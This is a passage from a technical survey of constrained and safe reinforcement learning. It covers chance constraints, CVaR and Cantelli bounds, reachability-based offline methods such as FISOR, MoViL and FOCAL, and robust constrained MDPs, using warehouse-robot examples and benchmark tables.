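The limit must therefore be 7 standard deviations above the average at α = 0.02 and about 9.95 at α = 0.01. If costs followed a normal distribution, 2.05 and 2.33 would be enough. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that no bound based only on the average and variance can be tighter without assumptions about the distribution, and that any policy that satisfies this condition also satisfies the CVaR condition.

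The table applies each condition to single trips in the original warehouse, where the aisle has a 2% chance of a collision that costs 50. The tolerance is 0.02 and the cost limit is 20.

| Condition | Largest share of trips through the aisle | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint itself | 100% | 10 |
| Expected number of collisions ≤ 0.02 | 100% | 10 |
| CVaR ≤ 20 | 40% | 7.6 |
| Markov: expected cost ≤ 0.4 | 40% | 7.6 |
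| Cantelli: average + 7σ ≤ 20 | 16% | 6.6 |

The union bound is exact here because a trip has at most one collision. CVaR is stricter because a collision's cost is far above the limit, and Cantelli's inequality is strictest because rare, high-cost collisions produce a large standard deviation. When costs vary little, Cantelli's inequality is much tighter than Markov's. If the electric car uses 80% of its battery on average with a standard deviation of 1%, the Cantelli condition at α = 0.01 gives 80 + 9.95 = 89.95%, which is within the limit. Markov's inequality would require the average to be at most 1%.

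### Estimating rare violations

An algorithm also has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of trajectories. The obvious method, an *indicator* estimator, counts the trajectories that exceed the limit. If the true probability is p and the algorithm runs N trajectories, the variance of the estimate divided by p² is (1−p)/(pN). With 1,000 trajectories and p = 0.01, about ten trajectories exceed the limit, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 31% of the true value. With p = 0.001, it is about 100%.

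Estimates of CVaR have a similar problem because they depend on the worst αN trajectories, which at α = 0.01 are ten out of 1,000. Tangri and Calliess showed that, under some regularity assumptions, the relative variance grows in proportion to 1/(pN) for indicators and 1/(αN) for CVaR. The same rates apply to the gradients that the algorithm uses to improve the policy. For the Cantelli condition the rate is 1/(fN), where f is the share of trajectories with any cost at all. The estimate therefore stays stable as α shrinks, but only if most trajectories have some cost, as they do when the cost is battery use or motor torque. In the warehouse only collisions incur a cost, so f is at most 2% and the advantage disappears.

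Tangri and Calliess built the Cantelli condition into CPO and called the result Canary. They compared it with two other versions of CPO, one that uses CVaR and one that counts violations, on three simulated tasks with α = 0.02 and 30 training runs each. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles that incur a cost. Each cell gives the average violation probability over the second half of training, the share of runs that kept it at or below 2%, and the reward.

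| Task | Canary | CVaR version | Violation counts | Reward without constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 | 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task but lost about 94% of the unconstrained reward on EcoAnt and PointGoal. On those two tasks, none of its runs satisfied the Cantelli condition, which requires the limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the average cost. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the average on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Canary still met the 2% tolerance because Cantelli's inequality is loose, so these results do not show that the algorithm can enforce its own constraint.

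Assuming a normal distribution would avoid this looseness but would be far too optimistic. At 6.1 standard deviations, it predicts a violation probability on the order of one in a billion, and the measured rate was about two million times higher. At 5.0 standard deviations, it predicts a probability on the order of one in ten million, and the measured rate was about 30,000 times higher.

Keswani and colleagues train a critic to predict the whole distribution of future cost. They prove that the error in CVaR is at most the critic's root-mean-square error over all quantiles, divided by √α. At α = 0.01, the CVaR estimate can therefore be off by up to ten times that error. Their algorithm instead updates its multiplier using the CVaR of recently completed trajectories, so errors in the critic do not affect the multiplier.

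### Calculating the violation probability backward

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, work with the original chance constraint instead of a stricter substitute. Their method applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. It calculates the probability of exceeding the cost limit backward from the end of a trajectory, as a Bellman recursion does for expected cost.

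The first step is to make the budget finite. The method divides cost into small units, rounds the starting budget down and rounds each step's charge up. It also sets aside an allowance for the discounted cost after a cut-off step H. Every rounding error therefore makes the policy look more dangerous than it is. For a policy that chooses action a in state s with budget b at step h, the violation probability q satisfies

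q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × q(s′, b′, h+1)

where the sum is over next states s′ and b′ is the budget left after the charge. At step H, q is 1 if the budget has gone negative and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the robot makes two trips through the original aisle with an undiscounted limit of 60. One collision keeps it within the limit, but two exceed it. After a collision on the first trip, the remaining budget is 10 and the probability of exceeding it on the second trip is 2%. Without a collision on the first trip, that probability is zero. The violation probability at the start is therefore 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

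Since the learner does not know the transition probabilities, Lu and Yi replace each one-step average with its highest value over a confidence set. For each state-action pair, this set contains every distribution of next states close enough to the observed frequencies, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They choose the direction of the divergence so that these distributions can include outcomes that never occurred in the samples. Suppose 100 sampled aisle trips include no collisions. With two state-action pairs, two possible outcomes each and 99% confidence, Lu and Yi's formula allows a collision rate of up to 9.4%. The violation probability for the two trips rises to 0.89%. With 1,000 collision-free samples, the highest collision rate in the set would be 1.2%.

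The resulting upper bound, which Lu and Yi call a *certificate*, also protects against selecting a policy because of a lucky estimate. If the confidence sets contain the true transition probabilities, the bound is valid for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose bound is at least a small margin below α. If no policy qualifies, it returns none.

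Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples the algorithm needs is

|S||A| × [1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²)]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With this many samples, the returned policy satisfies the chance constraint with high confidence. Its reward is at most ε below that of the best policy whose rounded violation probability is at least ρ below α, plus any shortfall from the solver. Lu and Yi prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.005, each term in the brackets is 4 million, and this applies to every state-action pair. The reward term is the same as for a problem without any constraint. Chance constraints therefore make planning harder, but they do not necessarily require more data than learning a good policy would anyway.

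Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power network with 14 connection points, where a battery charges and discharges to earn reward without overloading the lines. The tolerance was a generous 15%. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best deterministic policy in all 60. The version based on Markov's inequality returned no policy in tests with up to 10,000 samples per pair. With the true model, its best reward was only 0.2% lower, so in this case using Markov's inequality greatly increased the data needed but barely reduced the achievable reward.

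These results depend on strong assumptions. The learner must draw equally many fresh, independent samples from every state-action pair, as if it could place the robot in any situation and try any action. It must also know the costs, the rewards and a limit on how many next states each pair can lead to. The theory also assumes a *planning oracle*, a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the test. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy exactly is NP-hard. The theorem's rounding can also make the table very large. At γ = 0.99 and d = 1, it gives about 18 million combinations of budget and step for each state.

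### When the worst trajectories can be controlled

A method can target the right quantity and still fail to find a useful policy. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested when training can bring the highest-cost trajectories within the limit without losing the reward. They used Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and ran each trained policy for 100 trajectories. A policy counted as tail-safe if its ten highest-cost trajectories averaged a cost of at most 25, which is a CVaR constraint at α = 0.1.

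They first ran five standard expected-cost algorithms on three navigation tasks. The worst tenth of trajectories cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, so no result was tail-safe. The paper's title fits only one of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task. That was CPO on the easiest task, which met the limit on average with a cost of 19 but had a worst-tenth cost of 139. The other eight combinations exceeded the limit on average as well.

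Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger types of constraint in 38 training runs. The first avoided states from which a violation seemed inevitable, the second added the remaining budget to the state, the third set the multiplier from the worst recent trajectories, and the fourth used a critic that predicted the distribution of future cost. On the easiest task, stricter settings drove the reward toward zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. A robot that stood still would presumably have had a lower cost, so the failure reflects the training methods as well as the task's difficulty.

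The last experiment compared standard algorithms with OQ-SAC, which penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs and explores actions that look promising under optimistic estimates. The table shows reward, average cost and worst-tenth cost. The first four tasks involve walking or running with a speed limit, and the other four involve navigating among hazards.

| Task | OQ-SAC | Lagrangian soft actor-critic |
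|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 |
| Hopper | 2,877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 70 / 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 |

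OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of the four speed-limit tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth, Walker2d. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, OQ-SAC stayed tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming removed either its optimistic exploration or its emphasis on the worst predicted costs. In single runs, Lagrangian methods with a lower cost limit also produced tail-safe policies on speed-limit tasks.

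Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce safe, rewarding trajectories. On HalfCheetah, all evaluated OQ-SAC trajectories stayed within the limit, with a median reward of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe trajectories earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe trajectories were rewarding, but only 7% of all trajectories were safe. Their explanation is plausible because a running robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down slightly, whereas a hazard may lie directly in the path to the goal.

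Other differences between the two groups of tasks could also explain the result. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, with a single training run for each number. The policy was not tail-safe even with one hazard, where the worst-tenth cost was 41. That cost was 82 with four hazards, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen, but the result for two hazards did not fit the pattern.

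### Chance constraints and recorded data

All the learning methods tested in these studies need a simulator or fresh trajectories, as do two more applied methods. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) train a critic by trial and error to estimate the probability of staying safe, and correct actions that would lower it too much. They tested the method on robot arms, including real ones. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) simulate many spacecraft trajectories and require the relevant upper quantile to meet the limit. They describe the resulting guarantees as empirical, because they depend on the simulator and the number of samples.

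Wachi and colleagues' 2024 overview lists no offline method for joint chance constraints. Recent offline work still mostly limits expected cost. For example, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a feasible policy as one whose expected cost stays within the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar's offline method comes closest to a chance constraint because it tracks a budget along each trajectory. But that budget covers expected future cost, so a policy can meet it even if a large share of trajectories exceeds the limit.

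Part of Lu and Yi's method could probably be adapted to a fixed dataset. The confidence set for each state-action pair could be based on its number of records, with the most pessimistic transitions possible for pairs that have none. The upper bound on the violation probability should then remain valid, with some adjustment for how the data were collected. The data would not need to include every budget level, because the budget can be calculated from the costs once they are known.

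The operator would lose the assurance of getting a useful policy. In the warehouse, extra records of the detour do not narrow the confidence set for the aisle, and the learner cannot collect more data from the aisle. If a good policy depends on thinly covered pairs, the algorithm may reject it or return no policy. For expected-cost constraints, *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a violation bound proportional to 1/√(n·d_m), where n is the number of trajectories and d_m measures how well the data cover the least-visited pairs. If the aisle accounts for 1% of the records instead of half, the same accuracy takes 50 times as much data. Lu and Yi give no corresponding result for chance constraints. Robots with continuous positions and speeds pose a further problem because hardly any two records share exactly the same state.

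Markov's inequality and the union bound both turn the chance constraint into an expected-cost limit, so an operator could also use either one with an existing offline algorithm. With d = 10 and α = 0.05, Markov's inequality gives an expected-cost limit of 0.5, a tenth of the strictest limit in the benchmark comparisons. Errors in the cost critic matter even more at a limit that low.

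## Worst case over outcomes: staying out of unsafe states altogether

A designer who cannot accept any violation could set the tolerance of a chance constraint to zero. This gives an *almost-sure constraint*, under which the probability of a violation is zero. A *state-wise constraint* applies to every step instead of to a total:

h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

The violation function h is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. For a robot that must stop before a yellow line, h could be its distance in metres past the line, so h = −1.5 when the robot is 1.5 metres short of the line.

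An almost-sure constraint can still allow unsafe steps. Sauté RL aims to keep every trajectory within a budget, but a positive budget permits some unsafe steps. Zheng and colleagues therefore class this kind of constraint as soft, along with limits on expected cost. They reserve the term "hard constraint" for the rule that no step may be unsafe.

### Safe now, but too late to stop

Suppose the robot approaches the line at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is still moving at full speed 1.5 metres from the line, it is in a safe state, but no action can prevent it from crossing. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, call such states "potentially unsafe" and assume that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps. A policy that only checks whether the next state is safe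 would brake at the last moment and cross the line by almost 2 metres.

The robot therefore has to stay inside the feasible region, the states from which at least one policy can avoid every future violation. Control engineers find this region with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which assigns each state a *reachability value*:

V_h(s) = the minimum over policies of the maximum of h(s_t) over all steps t ≥ 0, starting from s

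V_h(s) is the smallest worst violation that any policy can achieve from state s. The state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. In the example, the best policy brakes as hard as possible. If the robot starts 1.5 metres from the line, it stops 0.5 metres past it, so V_h = 0.5. If it starts 2.5 metres away, it stops 0.5 metres short, so V_h = −0.5.

Q_h(s,a) is the same quantity when the robot first takes action a and then follows the safest policy. If the dynamics are deterministic, an action with Q_h ≤ 0 leads to another feasible state, where at least one such action exists. The robot can therefore stay safe forever by checking at each step that its next action has Q_h ≤ 0.

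An expected-cost limit of zero is equally strict in theory, but the expected future cost is exactly zero throughout the feasible region, and a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero. The reachability value can be well below zero in states far from danger, where small errors don't change the classification.

### Estimating the region from recorded actions

A critic can learn the reachability value from single transitions with a discounted Bellman operator:

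Q_h(s,a) ← (1−γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}, where V_h(s′) is the minimum of Q_h(s′,a′) over actions a′

The equation takes a maximum because the worst violation is either the present one or a later one. Without discounting, wrong critics could also satisfy the equation, such as one that predicts the highest possible violation in every state. Discounting leaves a single solution, which approaches the true value as γ approaches 1.

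Taking the minimum over actions is a problem offline because it selects actions whose danger the critic underestimates. Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, uses *reversed expectile regression* instead. It fits V_h(s) to the values Q_h(s,a) of recorded actions only, and weights squared errors nine times as heavily when V_h is above Q_h as when it is below. This pulls V_h toward the values of the safest recorded actions without evaluating any unrecorded ones.

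The fitted V_h can be far above the true minimum. The benchmark datasets record cost but not h, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 in states with zero cost and to 25 in all others. Suppose some of the recorded actions in a state are safe, with a Q_h near −1, and the rest have a Q_h near 25. The fitted V_h is then below zero only if at least nearly three quarters of the actions are safe. If half the drivers braked in time and half did not, FISOR would class the state as infeasible, even though braking would keep the car safe.

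### Reward inside the region, damage limitation outside

FISOR trains its reward critics on recorded actions too, with the heavier weight on the opposite side so that they approach the best recorded action. It then gives each recorded action a weight:

- In a feasible state, an action with Q_h ≤ 0 gets the weight exp(3A_r), where A_r is its reward advantage. An action with Q_h > 0 gets zero.
- In an infeasible state, every action gets the weight exp(−5A_h), where A_h = Q_h − V_h. Reward plays no role, and the least dangerous actions count most.

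The target policy's action probabilities are proportional to the behaviour policy's probabilities multiplied by these weights, so actions the behaviour policy never takes also have zero probability under the target policy. FISOR represents the target policy with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into actions by removing noise from corrupted examples. To train the model towards the target policy, FISOR only needs to multiply each example's training error by its weight. Zheng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and network capacity, the trained model samples exactly from the target policy. To choose an action, FISOR draws 16 from the model and executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

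None of the critics depends on the learned policy, so errors in the policy can't feed back into them. There is also no multiplier to tune.

### FISOR's results

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR under the same strict limits as the expected-cost methods, using the same settings for every task. Its average reward was 0.30 at a normalised cost of 0.35 on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 0.39 at a cost of 0.10 on the eight Bullet tasks. Unlike the expected-cost methods, it met the limit on all 17 tasks, but its average rewards were lower than CDT's, which were 0.50 and 0.63. On a swimming robot with a speed limit, FISOR's reward was −0.04.

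A stricter criterion alone does not produce these results. Zheng and colleagues also combined the reachability value with a Lagrange multiplier and a standard offline algorithm. On the Bullet tasks, this version had an average reward of −0.08 and a normalised cost of 17.13, compared with 0.42 and 5.45 for an offline version of Sauté RL. They attribute the poor result to the joint training of policy, critics and constraint.

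Further experiments replaced parts of FISOR one at a time. Replacing the reachability value with an ordinary cost critic lowered the average Bullet reward from 0.39 to −0.03 and raised the normalised cost from 0.10 to 1.12, mostly because of one drone task. On six navigation tasks with a simulated car, replacing the diffusion model with a simpler policy raised the average normalised cost from 0.53 to 2.27.

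Removing the training for infeasible states raised it even more, to 4.09. A policy that never left the feasible region would not need this training. The large effect suggests that the car often started in or entered states that FISOR classified as infeasible.

### Violations that the threshold permits

When h is either −1 or 25, V_h ≤ 0 does not guarantee zero violations, even if the critic is exact. If the first violation comes after k steps, the discounted operator gives the state a value of −1 + 26γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this is negative for any k of 325 or more. An electric car that set out with too little charge would count as feasible until it was fewer than 325 steps from running out, when it might be too late to turn back.

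Random outcomes loosen the threshold further, because a critic trained on squared errors averages over the possible next states. V_h ≤ 0 then means the average of γᵏ is at most 1/26, with γᵏ counted as zero for trajectories without a violation. This is a discounted chance constraint with a tolerance of about 3.8%, which the warehouse aisle meets with its 2% collision rate. A policy with a 0.04% chance of a violation at every step would also pass, although a third of its 1,000-step trajectories would contain a violation.

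Replacing 25 with 100 would lower the tolerance to 1%, but the expectile regression would then require about 92% of the recorded actions in a state to be safe. Zheng and colleagues chose 25 because FISOR worked best when its average predicted value was near zero, not because of any safety requirement.

### Correcting actions with a barrier function

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a *control barrier function*, a function B that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The robot may only take actions that satisfy

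dB/dt + κ(B) ≥ 0

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. If κ(B) = B, a robot at B = 2 may lose up to 2 units per second, and one at B = 0.1 may lose only 0.1. At the boundary B may not fall at all, so the robot cannot leave the set.

V-OCBF learns B from recorded transitions using FISOR's discounted recursion with the sign reversed, and also uses expectile regression. It differs from FISOR mainly in how it selects actions. An imitation policy proposes an action, and a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that software can solve at every step, finds the closest action that satisfies the condition. V-OCBF is therefore not restricted to a few sampled actions.

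However, calculating dB/dt requires a model of the dynamics. Tayal and colleagues learn one from the same data but use it only at run time, because training B with it would involve using its predictions for actions that aren't in the data.

In their main test, a simulated vehicle had to steer around an obstacle. Imitation alone avoided a collision in 48.9% of episodes, FISOR in 95.8% and V-OCBF in 98.3%. Training the barrier with the learned dynamics model reduced V-OCBF's rate to 94.6%, while using the true dynamics at run time raised it to 99.5%. The safety proof assumes an exact barrier and exact derivatives, and Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

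### Shrinking the safe set step by step

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, estimates safety without discounting. Its method, MoViL, starts with the set K₀ of all states that are safe now. K₁ contains the states in K₀ from which some action leads back into K₀ with probability one. K₂ contains the states in K₁ from which some action leads back into K₁ with probability one, and so on. From any state in K₂₀, the robot can stay safe for at least 20 more steps. The sets shrink toward the feasible region, and the paper proves that their limit is exactly that region under continuity conditions.

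Offline, MoViL trains one classifier per set. The classifier estimates the probability that the behaviour policy moves from a given state into the previous set without a violation. MoViL keeps the state if this probability is at least 10%, so one safe action in ten is enough. MoViL never restores a wrongly removed state, and removing it can cause states that lead to it to be removed too. To limit this, MoViL keeps any state that was followed by enough safe steps in the recordings.

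For deterministic systems, the paper proves that MoViL removes every infeasible state if the classifiers never overestimate this probability by 0.1 or more. If they also never underestimate it by more than 0.05, MoViL keeps every region in which the behaviour policy had at least a 15% chance of remaining at each step. These error bounds must hold in all states still under consideration, and a finite dataset cannot confirm that they do.

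The paper checks the learned region on a simulated car near a circular obstacle, where a fine grid gives the true region almost exactly. MoViL accepted 0.42% of the infeasible states and rejected 0.62% of the feasible ones. FISOR accepted no infeasible states but rejected 5.52% of the feasible ones. MoViL was more accurate overall, but only MoViL made the dangerous error of accepting infeasible states. The test does not show FISOR's weakness over long horizons, because any unavoidable collision with this obstacle happens within a few steps.

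MoViL first picks an action by imitating the highest-reward fifth of the recorded trajectories whose cost is at most 10. It executes that action if another pair of classifiers rates it at least 0.99 safe. Otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest predicted cost among ten candidates, even if that action would fail the same test.

### Gentler use of the same critics

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, also from November 2026, estimates the feasible region as FISOR does but changes how the policy learns from it. FISOR's exponential weights magnify critic errors. If a reward advantage is too high by 1, the action's weight is about 20 times too large, unless it reaches FISOR's cap of 100. The paper's method, FOCAL, instead shifts each recorded action slightly, toward higher predicted reward in feasible states and toward lower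 Q_h in infeasible ones. A second term keeps the new action close to the recorded one. The paper proves that random critic errors affect these updates much less than they affect uncapped exponential weights.

FOCAL generates actions with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns a state and a random latent vector into an action in a single pass. When the estimated V_h is closer to zero, FOCAL draws smaller latent vectors, which keeps its actions near typical behaviour. It generates 16 candidates and executes the most rewarding one with Q_h ≤ 0, or the one with the lowest Q_h if none qualifies. On a walking robot, FOCAL took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

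On nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, FOCAL had an average reward of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for FISOR, at the same normalised cost of 0.39. These are not the nine tasks that Zheng and colleagues used. The table compares the methods on the eight Bullet tasks. Its last column gives the normalised cost multiplied by the limit, because the papers use different limits.

| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Cost limit | Cost per trajectory |
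|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR, original paper | 0.39 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| FISOR, as tested in the MoViL paper | 0.43 | 0.17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.4 |
| FOCAL | 0.54 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.9 |

Both new methods achieve higher reward than FISOR. MoViL's advantage in cost is less certain, because FISOR's reported cost is more than three times as high in the MoViL paper as in its own, where it is close to MoViL's. FOCAL's result is almost the same as that of O3SRL, which constrains only expected cost, so average scores on these tasks do not show an advantage for the stricter worst-case criterion.

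### How close the methods come to zero

None of these methods eliminated violations. On Safety-Gymnasium, FISOR's normalised cost was 0.35 at a limit of 10, or about 3.5 units of cost per trajectory. On one task in which a car pushes a box, the cost was 8.9 units. FISOR's normalised cost was 0.00 on seven of the 17 tasks, but 20 test trajectories per trained policy are too few to rule out rare violations.

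Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that FISOR does not reach zero violations on some tasks and give two reasons. FISOR can apply its constraint only to states in the dataset, while the policy may visit others. It also learns only an approximation of the reachability value. The PROCO experiments showed that this estimate depends heavily on unsafe examples.

The FOCAL paper measured how often the estimated region was wrong. On three Bullet tasks, it examined all steps followed by a violation later in the same trajectory. The critic had classed the executed action as feasible at 12.5% to 25.7% of these steps. Later actions, rather than critic errors, may have caused some of these violations.

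On one of the three tasks, a car driving in a circle, FOCAL's main result was a normalised cost of 0.00. The error rates for this task imply that about one step in six was followed by a violation. The paper states that FOCAL offers no state-wise guarantee.

### The case for aiming at zero

Zheng and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit permits violations by design, which they consider unacceptable in safety-critical industry. They add that the best limit varies between tasks and takes engineering judgement to find, whereas a hard constraint removes this choice. FISOR's consistent results with one group of settings support this practical argument, although the value of 25 for unsafe states still acts as a hidden tolerance.

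The argument for a hard constraint is strongest when violations are avoidable and the data show how to avoid them. A robot can always stop before a line if it brakes early enough, so there is no reason to allow any crossings. But a hard constraint doesn't allow trading a tiny risk for a large benefit. An exact one rules out a shortcut that saves an hour if the shortcut has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a scratch.

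### When no state is feasible

Some systems have no feasible region. If wind gusts on a drone follow a normal distribution, their strength has no upper limit, so every position has some chance, however small, of a gust that pushes the drone into a wall. MoViL's exact recursion requires an action that leads to a safe state with probability one, so K₁ is already empty.

A small risk at every step also adds up over an unlimited horizon. If the risk of a violation is one in a million per step, only 0.1% of 1,000-step trajectories contain one, but a drone that flew forever would eventually commit a violation with probability one. The undiscounted criterion therefore puts this drone in the same category as one that crashes every minute. FISOR's discounted threshold would still separate the two, but only because it allows some violations.

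Zheng and colleagues say that FISOR may handle disturbances and probabilistic constraints poorly. A designer can restore a feasible region by assuming a maximum gust strength, but violations are then ruled out only if no gust exceeds that maximum. The alternative is a chance constraint with a very small tolerance, which allows for rare gusts but requires estimating how often they occur.

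## Worst case over models: constraints that hold in every plausible environment

Assuming a maximum gust strength gives the drone a feasible region, but only in a model that the designer has chosen. A *robust* CMDP replaces that single model with an uncertainty set U and requires the policy to meet the cost limit in every model in the set. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, write the problem in this form:

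maximise over π: min over P in U of R(π,P), subject to: max over P in U of C(π,P) ≤ d

R(π,P) and C(π,P) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π when the transition probabilities are P. The limit still applies to an average, so occasional accidents remain possible. If the warehouse aisle's average cost could be as high as 2 per trip, a limit of 0.5 allows the robot to use it on a quarter of trips instead of half.

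The model that gives a policy its lowest reward can differ from the model that gives it its highest cost. A delivery robot might earn its lowest reward in heavy traffic, because it keeps stopping, and incur its highest cost in light traffic, because it drives faster. The robust problem then combines the reward from one model with the cost from the other, even though the two models can't both be the true environment.

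### Sets that separate by state

A set usually contains infinitely many models, so an algorithm cannot check them one by one. The standard shortcut is to make the set *rectangular*, which means that the transition probabilities of each state-action pair can vary independently of all the others. Typically each pair has an estimated distribution of next states, and its own set U(s,a) contains every distribution within a radius β of that estimate. The worst-case cost of a policy then satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

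Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ × max over P in U(s,a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the average of Q(s′,a′) over the policy's actions in s′. The update differs from an ordinary Bellman backup only by one small maximisation for each state-action pair. If β limits the total variation distance, the maximisation moves up to β of probability from the next states with the lowest V to the one with the highest. If an action leads to a future cost of 20 with an estimated probability of 10%, and otherwise to no further cost, the estimated expected cost is 2. With β = 0.05, the worst-case expected cost is 3.

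Without rectangularity, even evaluating one fixed policy can be intractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a map of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The towns become states, and there are no decisions to make. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities that use only existing roads and for which the probabilities of arriving in each town also add up to 1. This last condition links the towns, so the set is not rectangular. If only the home town gives a reward, the worst model keeps the process away from home for as long as possible, and the worst-case return reaches a certain minimum exactly when the round trip exists. An efficient method for finding the worst-case return would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which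 is NP-hard. Grand-Clément also treats a milder condition, *s-rectangularity*, which allows links between the actions in one state but not between states. Under this condition, worst-case evaluation is still tractable when the set for each state is simple enough.

Rectangularity makes the computation easier by including implausible models. Suppose the same forklifts serve two aisles, and an unknown share p of them is in the first. The robot drives through both, with a collision probability of 4% × p in the first and 4% × (1−p) in the second. The expected number of collisions is 0.04 whatever p is. A rectangular set allows p = 1 in the first aisle and p = 0 in the second, as if every forklift were in both places, so the worst case doubles to 0.08.

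Small deviations from the estimated model also accumulate over a trajectory. If the estimated model never fails but the set allows a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 steps, the worst model fails on 63% of trajectories. Whether the set allows such failures depends on the distance measure. A total variation set can include transitions to states that the estimated model never reaches. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, in the direction most robust methods use, only allows models that reweight outcomes with nonzero probability under the estimated model. Such a KL set built around collision-free records therefore contains no model with collisions, however large its radius.

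### Why one multiplier may not be enough

The mixing argument behind strong duality for ordinary CMDPs fails when reward and cost come from different worst-case models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state counterexample, which can be pictured as a maintenance problem. A machine earns 1 for each step at work and nothing in the workshop, where every visit lasts one step. At work, it can carry on or request maintenance, and a request succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. The machine must also spend a minimum amount of discounted time in the workshop. The worst case for reward is 75%, because the machine then leaves work more often, but for the maintenance requirement it is 25%.

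With γ = 0.5 and a required workshop time of 0.1, the best policy requests maintenance with probability 0.42 and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. The lowest upper bound from any multiplier is 1.755, so strong duality fails. (Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet, but their formulas also give a gap at attainable levels like this one.)

The gap depends on how the policy may randomise. A machine that tossed a weighted coin once per trajectory, and then requested maintenance either at every opportunity or never, would reach the full 1.755. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong duality holds for a different class of policies. They also note that a primal-dual algorithm may still find the best policy when there is a duality gap.

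RRPO does not use a Lagrange multiplier. It treats the reward as another constraint, whose target is the best worst-case reward of any acceptable policy so far. Each round, it evaluates the current policy in the worst model for each constraint and for the reward. If a safety constraint is violated by more than a tolerance, the next update reduces that violation. If the safety constraints hold within the tolerance but the reward is below its target, the update raises the reward. If the reward also meets its target, RRPO stores the policy and resets the target.

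After T rounds, the stored policy's violation and its shortfall in reward are both at most on the order of 1/√T + c, where c is the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. The guarantee is therefore weakest for large sets, where robustness matters most. The first version of the paper left out c, a mistake that came to light in the public review discussion.

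### What a sample guarantee requires

In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) studied how many samples are needed to solve a robust CMDP. They showed that a policy that looks only at the present state can be worse than one that remembers the past, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular, because the best action near the end of a trajectory can depend on the cost already incurred. Their algorithm therefore adds the remaining budget to the state. It works backward from the last step and solves a small linear program for each combination of state and budget.

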